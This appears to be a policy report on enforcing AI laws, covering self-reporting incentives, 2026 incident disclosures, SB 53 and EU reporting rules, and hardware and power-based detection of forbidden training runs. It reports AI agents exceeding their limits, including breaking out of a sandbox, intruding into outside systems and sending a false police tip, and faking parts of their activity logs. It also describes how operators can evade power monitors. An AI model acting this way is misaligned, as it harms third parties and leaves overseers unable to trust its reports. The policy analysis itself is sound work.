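The agency, however, learns of many more violations. Suppose it oversees 100 companies, 20 of which would gain enough from a violation to commit one. Without self-reports, it inspects 25 companies at random, catches about five violators and collects $200 million. With self-reports, all 20 violators come forward and pay $198 million in total. The agency then has to inspect only a quarter of the other 80, which means 20 inspections instead of 25. It also learns of the 15 violations it would have missed and can order those companies to stop.

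The agency must continue those 20 inspections even though inspectors find no violations. If it cut them, companies could safely hide their violations and would stop reporting, which is the same commitment problem as in the inspection game. Kaplow and Shavell also note the odd result that, when inspectors make mistakes, only innocent companies pay the full fine, because every guilty company has already reported.

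Reports also cost money to process. Suppose a city inspects 4% of employers that use hiring software, an inspection costs $2,000, and handling a payment costs $200. Each self-report saves an average of $80 in inspections but adds $192 in paperwork, because the city now processes a payment from every violator instead of one in 25. For minor violations, a self-reporting scheme may not be worth running.

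US export enforcement gives far larger discounts than the formula would. GlobalFoundries, which reported its own unlicensed shipments, paid $500,000 when the legal maximum was about $34 million. Assuming a 25% chance of detection and the maximum fine, the formula gives a penalty of about $8.5 million. Most exporters settle for less than the maximum, so the real discount was smaller than it looks, but an exporter could still conclude that breaking the rules and then confessing is cheap.

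### Money spent on hiding

Violators also spend money to avoid detection. The economist Robert Innes added this to the model in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (2001) and found that self-reporting has a further benefit, because a company that reports has no reason to pay for concealment.

Suppose the company facing the $40 million fine can spend $2 million on concealment to cut its chance of detection from 25% to 15%. Its expected fine falls to $6 million, so staying silent costs it $8 million, including the concealment. It will report only if the reduced penalty is below $8 million, so an agency that charged $9.9 million would get no reports. At $7.9 million, deterrence stays about the same, the company saves the $2 million, and the evidence survives.

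Some concealment happens too early for a penalty discount to prevent it. If engineers discuss a skipped safety test only by phone, they limit the evidence before anybody decides whether to report.

### When detection is close to zero

The discount works only because a company that stays silent risks being caught. In the table, the fine stays at $40 million, and the company would gain $5 million by breaking the rule.

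| Chance of detection | Most that a violator would pay to report | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 million | Complies |
| 10% | $4 million | Violates, then reports |
| 1% | $400,000 | Violates, then reports |
| 0% | Nothing | Violates, and reports only if it is free |

If the agency kept the reduced penalty at $9.9 million when the chance of detection was 1%, no violator would report. If it lowered the penalty to just under $400,000, violators would report but the rule would deter almost nobody. Self-reporting therefore makes a given amount of detection more useful but cannot replace it. Kaplow and Shavell prove that an optimal scheme with self-reporting always includes some inspection.

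Low maximum fines cause a similar failure. A developer that gained $100 million from each violation of SB 53 could report every one, pay less than the $1 million maximum fine, and keep more than $99 million each time.

Companies also differ in how well they can hide violations. Suppose half of all violators have a 45% chance of detection and the other half have a 5% chance, so the average is still 25%. If the penalty for self-reporting is reduced to $9.9 million, the first group reports. The second group, whose violations are the best hidden, stays silent because it expects to pay only $2 million. The reduced penalty also weakens deterrence for the first group, whose expected penalty drops from $18 million to $9.9 million.

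One partial remedy is to shrink the discount as evidence builds up. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police know little and a small one when they already have a strong case. For example, a developer that reports before any investigation could pay a quarter of the fine, while one that waits for a subpoena could pay nearly all of it.

### Violations the company has not found

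A lower penalty for self-reporting cannot lead a company to report a violation it does not know about. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. This problem is severe for AI developers because their models can do things that no employee ordered or saw.

Looking for violations can increase a developer's liability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its safeguards has failed in a way that breaks a rule. If it doesn't check, the regulator has a 5% chance of finding such a failure, so the expected fine is $400,000. An internal audit would cost $1 million. If the audit found a failure, employees would know about it and there would be records, which would raise the chance of detection to 25% and the cost of reporting to about $10 million. The audit therefore has an expected cost of $3 million,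 so a developer that cares only about fines won't carry it out.

Forgiving the whole fine for violations that a company finds itself would not solve the problem in this example, because the audit alone costs more than the expected fine. The fine for an undiscovered violation would have to exceed $100 million before the audit paid for itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) that a regulator can correct these incentives by basing the fine on how hard the company looked for violations. Since a regulator often can't observe that effort, they suggested substitutes, such as whether the company disclosed and fixed the violation. A legislature could also require companies to look for violations.

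Developers have other reasons to look for failures. A failed safeguard can harm customers and damage the product, and most engineers would want to know about it.

### The audit policy of the US environmental agency

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines to companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation some other way, the reduction is 75%. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by not complying, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

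*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. This fits the theory that self-reports depend on a credible threat of detection, though regulators may also have targeted facilities that had more to disclose.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same two researchers, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that regulators had been reasonable to shift inspections away from these facilities. However, the facilities volunteered, so managers who were already planning to improve may have been the most likely to join.

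The third result is less encouraging. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. An AI regulator that copied the policy should expect many reports of late documents and few of abandoned safeguards. Such reports would still be useful under an ordinary-harm rule, because fixing many small violations reduces the total harm. They would help less under a catastrophic-risk rule, because companies have the most reason to hide the violations that matter most.

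### What developers disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role within days. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests.

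A case from May, in which a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site, took much longer to become public. OpenAI confirmed it only in September, after Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported.

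OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure framework that month and published six incidents under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On October 6 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more would follow but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later OpenAI published four more, including two that it rated "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed for months. That brought the total to 19, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

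Anthropic also reported an incident late. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

### Eighty-three days in Australia

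The best-documented delay concerns an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gains unauthorized access and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
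| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. California's rule for critical incidents requires a report within 15 days of discovery. Under that rule, the report would have been due by August 27 at the latest, at least two weeks before OpenAI made it. Only better monitoring would have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

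The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive." But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and announced an inquiry, which will also examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

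Australian security agencies had not detected the breach before OpenAI reported it, so OpenAI might never have faced an inquiry if it had stayed silent. Other developers could conclude that disclosure will hurt them. Australia could reduce that risk by punishing the delay in reporting and promising more lenient treatment to companies that report within days.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee speed either. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, must notify Australia's privacy regulator of serious data breaches. It took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 breaches between mid-2018 and mid-2025, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

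### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, that results in death or bodily injury;
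- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

The first three categories require actual harm. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. Lawmakers added the harm requirement to some of the categories by amendment, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The requirement leaves out most near misses, which is a serious gap in a rule about catastrophic risk.

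At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the incident belonged to the fourth category. That argument would depend on whether the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Act includes no method for measuring such an increase.

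The public can't check how developers interpret these definitions, because California's public records law does not cover the reports. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a developer, but the Act does not reduce the fine if the developer also admits a violation. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

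New York's law will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in January 2027, but that will not help when an incident falls outside the definition. Ziosi writes that California's remaining tasks include getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

### OpenAI's request and the European definition

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) quotes the request in full.

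A duty to monitor would address the incentive not to look for incidents, because a developer that avoided the 15-day reporting deadline by not looking would be violating that duty. California would still have to widen its definition of a critical safety incident, or developers could lawfully choose not to report conduct they discover that falls outside the current definition.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, points out that OpenAI's wording is also narrow. It would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. It might not cover the German wiki if the agents took no confidential information, and it would not cover the false police tip, because the model did not have to break into anything.

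The request may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, says that costly monitoring could protect established developers from newer rivals, though he adds that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. California could limit this effect by applying the duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

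In the EU, the duty to report turns on the definition of a "serious incident." The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
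- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An intrusion like the Australian one, with no injuries and no personal data taken, might meet none of these conditions. An intrusion that exposed personal data would be more likely to qualify, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. The voluntary Code of Practice is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Because the deadline depends on when they learn this, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time, as in California.

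### Compliance, detection or neither

A count of disclosures depends on three quantities:

incidents disclosed = incidents that occurred × share the developer notices × share it discloses

OpenAI's 19 disclosures are compatible with very different totals.

| Share noticed | Share of those disclosed | Incidents that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | about 24 |
| 50% | 50% | 76 |
| 20% | 50% | 190 |

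The disclosures show that at least 19 incidents happened, but they are not evidence of good compliance or good detection. California did not require a report even of the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosures reveal little about whether developers obey its reporting rule. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach. Employees apparently knew about the German wiki incident, but the company still said nothing.

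OpenAI's disclosures show that it eventually looked for incidents, and that it reported at least one breach the victim had missed. The large number of cases from May and June may reflect where its reviewers searched as much as when its agents misbehaved. A company that had not searched would have had fewer incidents to disclose and might have looked safer.

The silence of other developers is even weaker evidence that they have had no incidents. KQED warned in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI could have had similar incidents without revealing them, and within days Meta disclosed one. If customers and regulators judge developers by the number of incidents they publish, they will reward the developers that do the least to find them.

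A regulator could learn more by asking developers how many runs they reviewed and how they chose them, and by collecting incidents that outsiders found. If outsiders had found 20 incidents and the developer had already recorded five of them, the developer would be noticing about a quarter of incidents of that kind. Outsiders tend to notice incidents that disrupt their systems, so the estimate would not apply to incidents such as an agent copying a file without leaving a trace.

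## Engineering estimates: detecting forbidden AI training

A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check than most AI rules, because a very large run needs equipment that is hard to hide, whereas skipping a safety test needs no extra equipment. For example, a three-month run of 10^26 FLOPs needs 30,000 H100 chips, which together draw roughly 30 megawatts continuously.

None of the laws described so far bans large training runs. The state and EU laws use computing thresholds only to assign duties, so their enforcers may want to know whether a developer has concealed a run above the threshold. Researchers have designed detection methods mainly for stricter rules, such as a treaty that caps the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals, four of which set a firm cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOPs.

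### Sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for catching forbidden training runs. Software built into each AI chip would, at random moments, save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would use a register of chip owners to pick chips at random, check them for tampering, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for the matching records. They would then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the records were genuine.

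Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of a forbidden run. Suppose a fraction f of a company's chips carry such evidence. A randomly chosen chip has none with probability 1 − f. If inspectors pick s chips from a much larger stock, the chance that none of them carries evidence is (1 − f)^s, so

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^s

For a 90% chance of detection when f is small, inspectors need to check about 2.3/f chips.

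Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for a year on the forbidden part of a run. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the 4,000 will save at least one in a given month, so f is 3.8%. Inspecting 10 chips gives a 32% chance of catching the run, and inspecting 60, or about five a month, raises that to 90%.

Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, assuming that the chips are H100s running at full capacity.

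| Limit on training (FLOPs) | Inspections of a company with 100,000 chips | Inspections of a world stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (about the size of GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Raising the limit tenfold cuts the number of inspections needed to about a tenth, because a forbidden run then occupies more chips. The figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a fingerprint saved before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. An authority that wants to catch smaller violations can plan its inspections around a lower threshold.

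In another calculation, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. Catching a training run of 10^25 FLOPs anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips, which would double the number of inspectors needed to around 470. With a limit of 10^26 FLOPs, about 47 inspectors would be enough.

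### Which parts exist

Some of the necessary hardware is already on the market. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips that can process data without revealing it to outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic using such features. But researchers have repeatedly broken comparable security features, sometimes on small budgets. If the chips already in use turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

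The 90% figure describes a system that nobody has built, because other parts of Shavit's scheme are missing too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that monitoring software that could prove nobody had tampered with it does not yet exist. Shavit also left open how to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, because other researchers had already defeated the first published method. Random sampling requires a complete list of chips, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no publicly known owner.

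### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues set out six ways to verify compliance, which they call layers. Each could in principle do the whole job alone.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip computed | Chips may be insecure or come from untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
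| Physical sensors | Power use and other signals, compared with declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved problems of analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who come forward | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

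Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them at short notice. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that violators could get around chip features, taps and sensors until engineers made substantial progress. Some of that work is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording the traffic between a data center's AI clusters and the outside world. The recordings would provide raw evidence of what a known data center does but would not help find an unknown one.

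The layers that rely on people work best when a project is large. OpenAI credited 85 core contributors to GPT-4. If 85 people knew that a run was forbidden, and each had the 2% yearly chance of reporting it used in the earlier whistleblower example, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 82%. If AI systems took over most of the work and only ten people knew, the chance would be 18%.

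Whatever layers it uses, an authority has four things to establish:

- developers describe their declared computing accurately;
- the declared computing follows the rules;
- known data centers do no large undeclared work;
- no large data centers are hidden.

Violators will train where they are least likely to be caught. If the authority would catch 90% of forbidden runs in known data centers but only 30% of those in hidden ones, a well-informed violator will use a hidden one, so the detection probability is 30%. Better monitoring of known data centers would not raise that probability.

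### Hidden chips and data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centers is the part of verification most likely to fail. They draw on data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

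Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Smugglers may have moved some of those. If each is as powerful as an H100, a million chips could carry out more than 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOPs at once. That is an upper bound on hidden capacity, since many of the chips are probably scattered among small, lawful owners.

A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. The facilities Epoch AI has identified hold just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask the known owners where the rest are.

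How easily an authority could find a data center depends on its size. The third column of the table is calculated from the figure of 30,000 H100s for three months.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to train with 10^26 FLOPs | How detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 weeks | Mostly detectable, and difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9 months | Mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it |
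| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.5 years | Much harder to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 75 years | No distinctive features visible from outside |

An authority can't rule out a secret site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to hide it. The 10-megawatt boundary is also uncertain because it comes from one small study of satellite images, in which software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than that software.

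Given these sizes, a high cap is easier to enforce. A single site small enough to escape detection by satellite would need years to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOPs. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach a cap of 10^25 in nine months, and one with 100 could reach 10^24, the lowest cap in the treaty proposals, in the same time. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so the cap has to fall over time to keep covering the same danger, which makes violations harder to find.

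Newly made chips are easier to track than those already sold. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Governments could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a known data center. The unregistered stock would then stop growing and slowly become obsolete.

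### Detecting training from power use

At a known data center, a power meter may reveal training without anyone inspecting the chips. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' requests usually doesn't produce this pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide anything, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of simulated power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough.

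They then tested eight kinds of concealment. Only one often defeated the software, and its strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the software still caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In small experiments, the strongest version also required 93% more computing power to produce an equally good model. Another version, which hid less, required 267% more.

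Watching for longer would not catch many of the remaining 13%, because nearly all of them gave a signal too weak for this test ever to flag. The runs differed greatly from one another, so hundreds of recordings of the same run gave far fewer than hundreds of independent chances to catch it.

The power data in this study came from a computer model because companies keep measurements from real data centers private. The software detects a rhythm in power use that some ordinary workloads share, so an alarm justifies an investigation but does not prove a violation. If an authority ran a separate one-day test at each of 1,000 data centers every day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm a day, which a small team could follow up.

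Experiments on single chips use real measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current sensor on a chip's power supply to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. The disguises tested reduced the chip's output by between 28% and 69%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce and reached 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator could also falsify readings from its own chips, whereas an outside authority can own and seal a separate sensor.

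*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that learns what a chip's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If someone corrupted that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

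Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing a chip did, because some calculations use far more energy than others. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Even if an inspector also checked one basic property of the declared work, an operator could hide computing equal to at least 41% of a chip's capacity, and possibly as much as 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity here means the most declared work the chip could do, and other kinds of work can run faster. Several further checks and assumptions, some not yet practical, reduced the upper limit to 5.9%. If that limit held for a company with 100,000 chips, the company could still hide up to 5,900 chips' worth of computing, more than the 4,000 chips in the sampling example.

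### Combining checks

Several weak checks can make a strong system if they fail for unrelated reasons. If three independent checks each catch half of all forbidden runs, a forbidden run has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of escaping all three.

Together, checks miss more forbidden runs when they share a weakness. Suppose 20% of forbidden runs take place in hidden data centers that none of the three checks covers. To catch half of all forbidden runs, each check must then catch 62.5% of those in known data centers. Together, the three checks miss about 5% of the runs in known data centers and all of those in hidden ones, or 24% of the total. Adding a fourth check of the same kind lowers this only to 22%, while adding a check that finds half of the hidden data centers instead lowers it to 14%.

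Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent," but nobody has measured how often they fail together. Chip sampling, network taps and power meters all depend on knowing where the chips are. A violator who learns of a shared weakness will exploit it, so the share of runs in hidden data centers would rise above 20%.

Evading one check can also make a company easier to catch with another. A company that needs 93% more computing power to hide from a power meter may have to use 93% more chips. In the sampling example, that would raise the chance of detection from 90% to 99% with the same 60 inspections. Getting around a technical check may also require the help of engineers, any of whom could report it. An authority should therefore prefer checks that are hard to evade together, even if another combination has slightly better detection rates when each check is tested separately.

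### Safety tests and internal use

Chip counts and power meters can help enforce a cap on training, but neither they nor cloud providers' records can show whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised. A test may use a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, so skipping it barely changes the data center's power use.

Rules on internal use are no easier to check from outside. A meter might show that a data center is running models, but not whether the users are customers or the developer's own staff, or what they ask the models to do. Sensors can also miss small-scale use because it falls within their margin of error. Shavit points out that once a model exists, people can copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer chips. Monitoring large training runs therefore reveals little about what happens to a model afterwards.

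Baker and colleagues suggest that, with the more complete layers, an authority could in principle run required tests on a declared model inside a secure computer that reveals only the result. This would confirm that the developer's model had passed, provided the declared model was the one the developer actually used. Experts would still have to decide whether the test measured the danger.

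## How much violation can be tolerated: ordinary harms and catastrophes

An enforcer that can't catch every violation has to decide how many to tolerate. Under an ordinary-harm rule, it can compare the cost of more enforcement with the harm that enforcement would prevent. Under a catastrophic-risk rule, a legislature can decide what yearly chance of disaster it will accept and calculate the highest violation rate that stays within that limit. That rate may be so low that no inspector could confirm it was being met.

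### When more enforcement costs more than it saves

The total yearly cost of an imperfectly enforced rule is

total cost = harm per violation × number of violations + cost of enforcement

As in Becker's model, enforcement should grow until preventing one more violation would cost more than the harm that violation would do. Stigler similarly argued that the last dollar spent on enforcement should do as much good as it would elsewhere. If a city's restaurant inspectors prevent $3 of harm for every extra dollar, its AI inspectors should get a larger budget only if they would prevent at least as much.

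Suppose 10,000 employers use hiring software, 30% of them violate a rule, and each violation does $5,000 of harm a year. The total harm is $15 million a year. Cutting the violation rate to 20% would prevent 1,000 violations and $5 million of harm a year. If the extra enforcement costs $8 million a year, it isn't worth doing.

This doesn't mean the city should accept 30%. Early reductions are usually the cheapest, because a reminder letter may be enough for an employer that forgot its audit, while an employer that hides its violation has to be investigated. The table splits the same $8 million into five illustrative steps.

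| Cut in the violation rate | Extra yearly cost | Yearly harm prevented | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 28% | $0.4 million | $1 million | Yes |
| 28% to 26% | $0.8 million | $1 million | Yes |
| 26% to 24% | $1.4 million | $1 million | No |
| 24% to 22% | $2.2 million | $1 million | No |
| 22% to 20% | $3.2 million | $1 million | No |

The city should stop at 26%, after spending $1.2 million to prevent $2 million of harm. By this test, 2,600 violators are tolerable, though the city would still penalize any it caught.

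The result depends heavily on the estimated harm. At $12,000 per violation, the city should continue down to 22%. The cost of complying matters too, and Stigler complained that enforcement agencies tend to ignore the costs they impose on those they regulate. If compliance costs each employer $1,000 a year, preventing a violation that does $5,000 of harm saves society only $4,000, and the step from 28% to 26% breaks even.

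An agency can't determine from its usual statistics when to stop increasing enforcement spending. Stigler's example was the US Federal Trade Commission, which reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants for false labels on furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of about $1.3 million. That is about $6,000 per case, but the agency couldn't determine from these figures how many violations the inspections prevented or how many another $1 million would have prevented. To apply the rule, a city would need to measure the violation rate before and after a change in spending, for example with random audits.

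### Rights and the people who bear the harm

One objection is that public savings don't justify violating a person's rights. An applicant whom an employer rejects because of race has suffered a legal wrong as well as a financial loss, and saving taxpayers $8 million doesn't cancel that wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether, and how far, harms such as discrimination fit into the language of risk management.

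The savings and the harm also fall on different people. A city that decided against the $8 million program would still be $3 million better off after paying the applicants $5 million in compensation, but it can't compensate the victims of violations it never discovers, because it doesn't know who they are.

The harm may also fall mainly on one group, which the total doesn't show. Suppose 80% of the $13 million of harm remaining at a 26% violation rate falls on a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The average member of that group then loses 36 times as much as the average applicant outside it.

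Even a city that regarded every applicant's right as absolute would have a limited number of inspectors, so it would still have to choose where to send them. These objections do affect how it should choose. It could start with employers whose tools repeatedly harm the same group, even if that prevented fewer violations overall. It could also set a minimum level of enforcement for every group, and let applicants sue on their own behalf so that their protection doesn't depend entirely on the city's budget.

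### A yearly limit on catastrophe

Comparing costs works less well for a catastrophe because the victims may be dead, no company could pay for the damage, and society can't average out a bad year against many good ones. A legislature can instead set a risk budget, the highest yearly probability of catastrophe it will accept from the regulated activity.

Let N be the number of regulated acts a year, such as releases of frontier models, and v the share of them that violate the rule. Let q be the chance that a violation causes a catastrophe. On average there are Nv violations a year, so the yearly chance of a catastrophe is approximately Nvq when that number is small. If it must not exceed the risk budget B, then

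v ≤ B / (N × q)

Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 50 models a year, each violation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the legislature accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. The violation rate must then stay below 0.1% / (50 × 1%), or 0.2%, which is one violation every ten years. The tolerable rate under the hiring rule was 130 times higher.

This calculation assumes that lawful releases are perfectly safe. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, divides a system's total risk budget among its datasets, hardware and models, and a legislature could similarly divide its budget between lawful and unlawful releases. If each lawful release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, 50 of them use up half of the 0.1% budget, and the tolerable violation rate drops to 0.1%. If each carries a 1 in 50,000 chance, they use up the whole budget and no violations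 are tolerable. The rule itself is then too weak, and better enforcement can't fix that weakness.

### How far the answer depends on disputed numbers

The table shows the highest tolerable violation rate for different values of q and B, again with 50 releases a year.

| Yearly risk budget (B) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

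The largest figure, 20%, is 10,000 times the smallest, 0.002%. The developers could commit ten violations a year at the largest figure and one in a thousand years at the smallest.

Nobody has measured q for any AI rule. Experts' published estimates of the overall chance that AI causes a catastrophe differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction. These estimates cover AI as a whole, usually over decades, so they can't be used as values of q. Experts who disagree this much about the total risk are also unlikely to agree about the risk from one skipped test.

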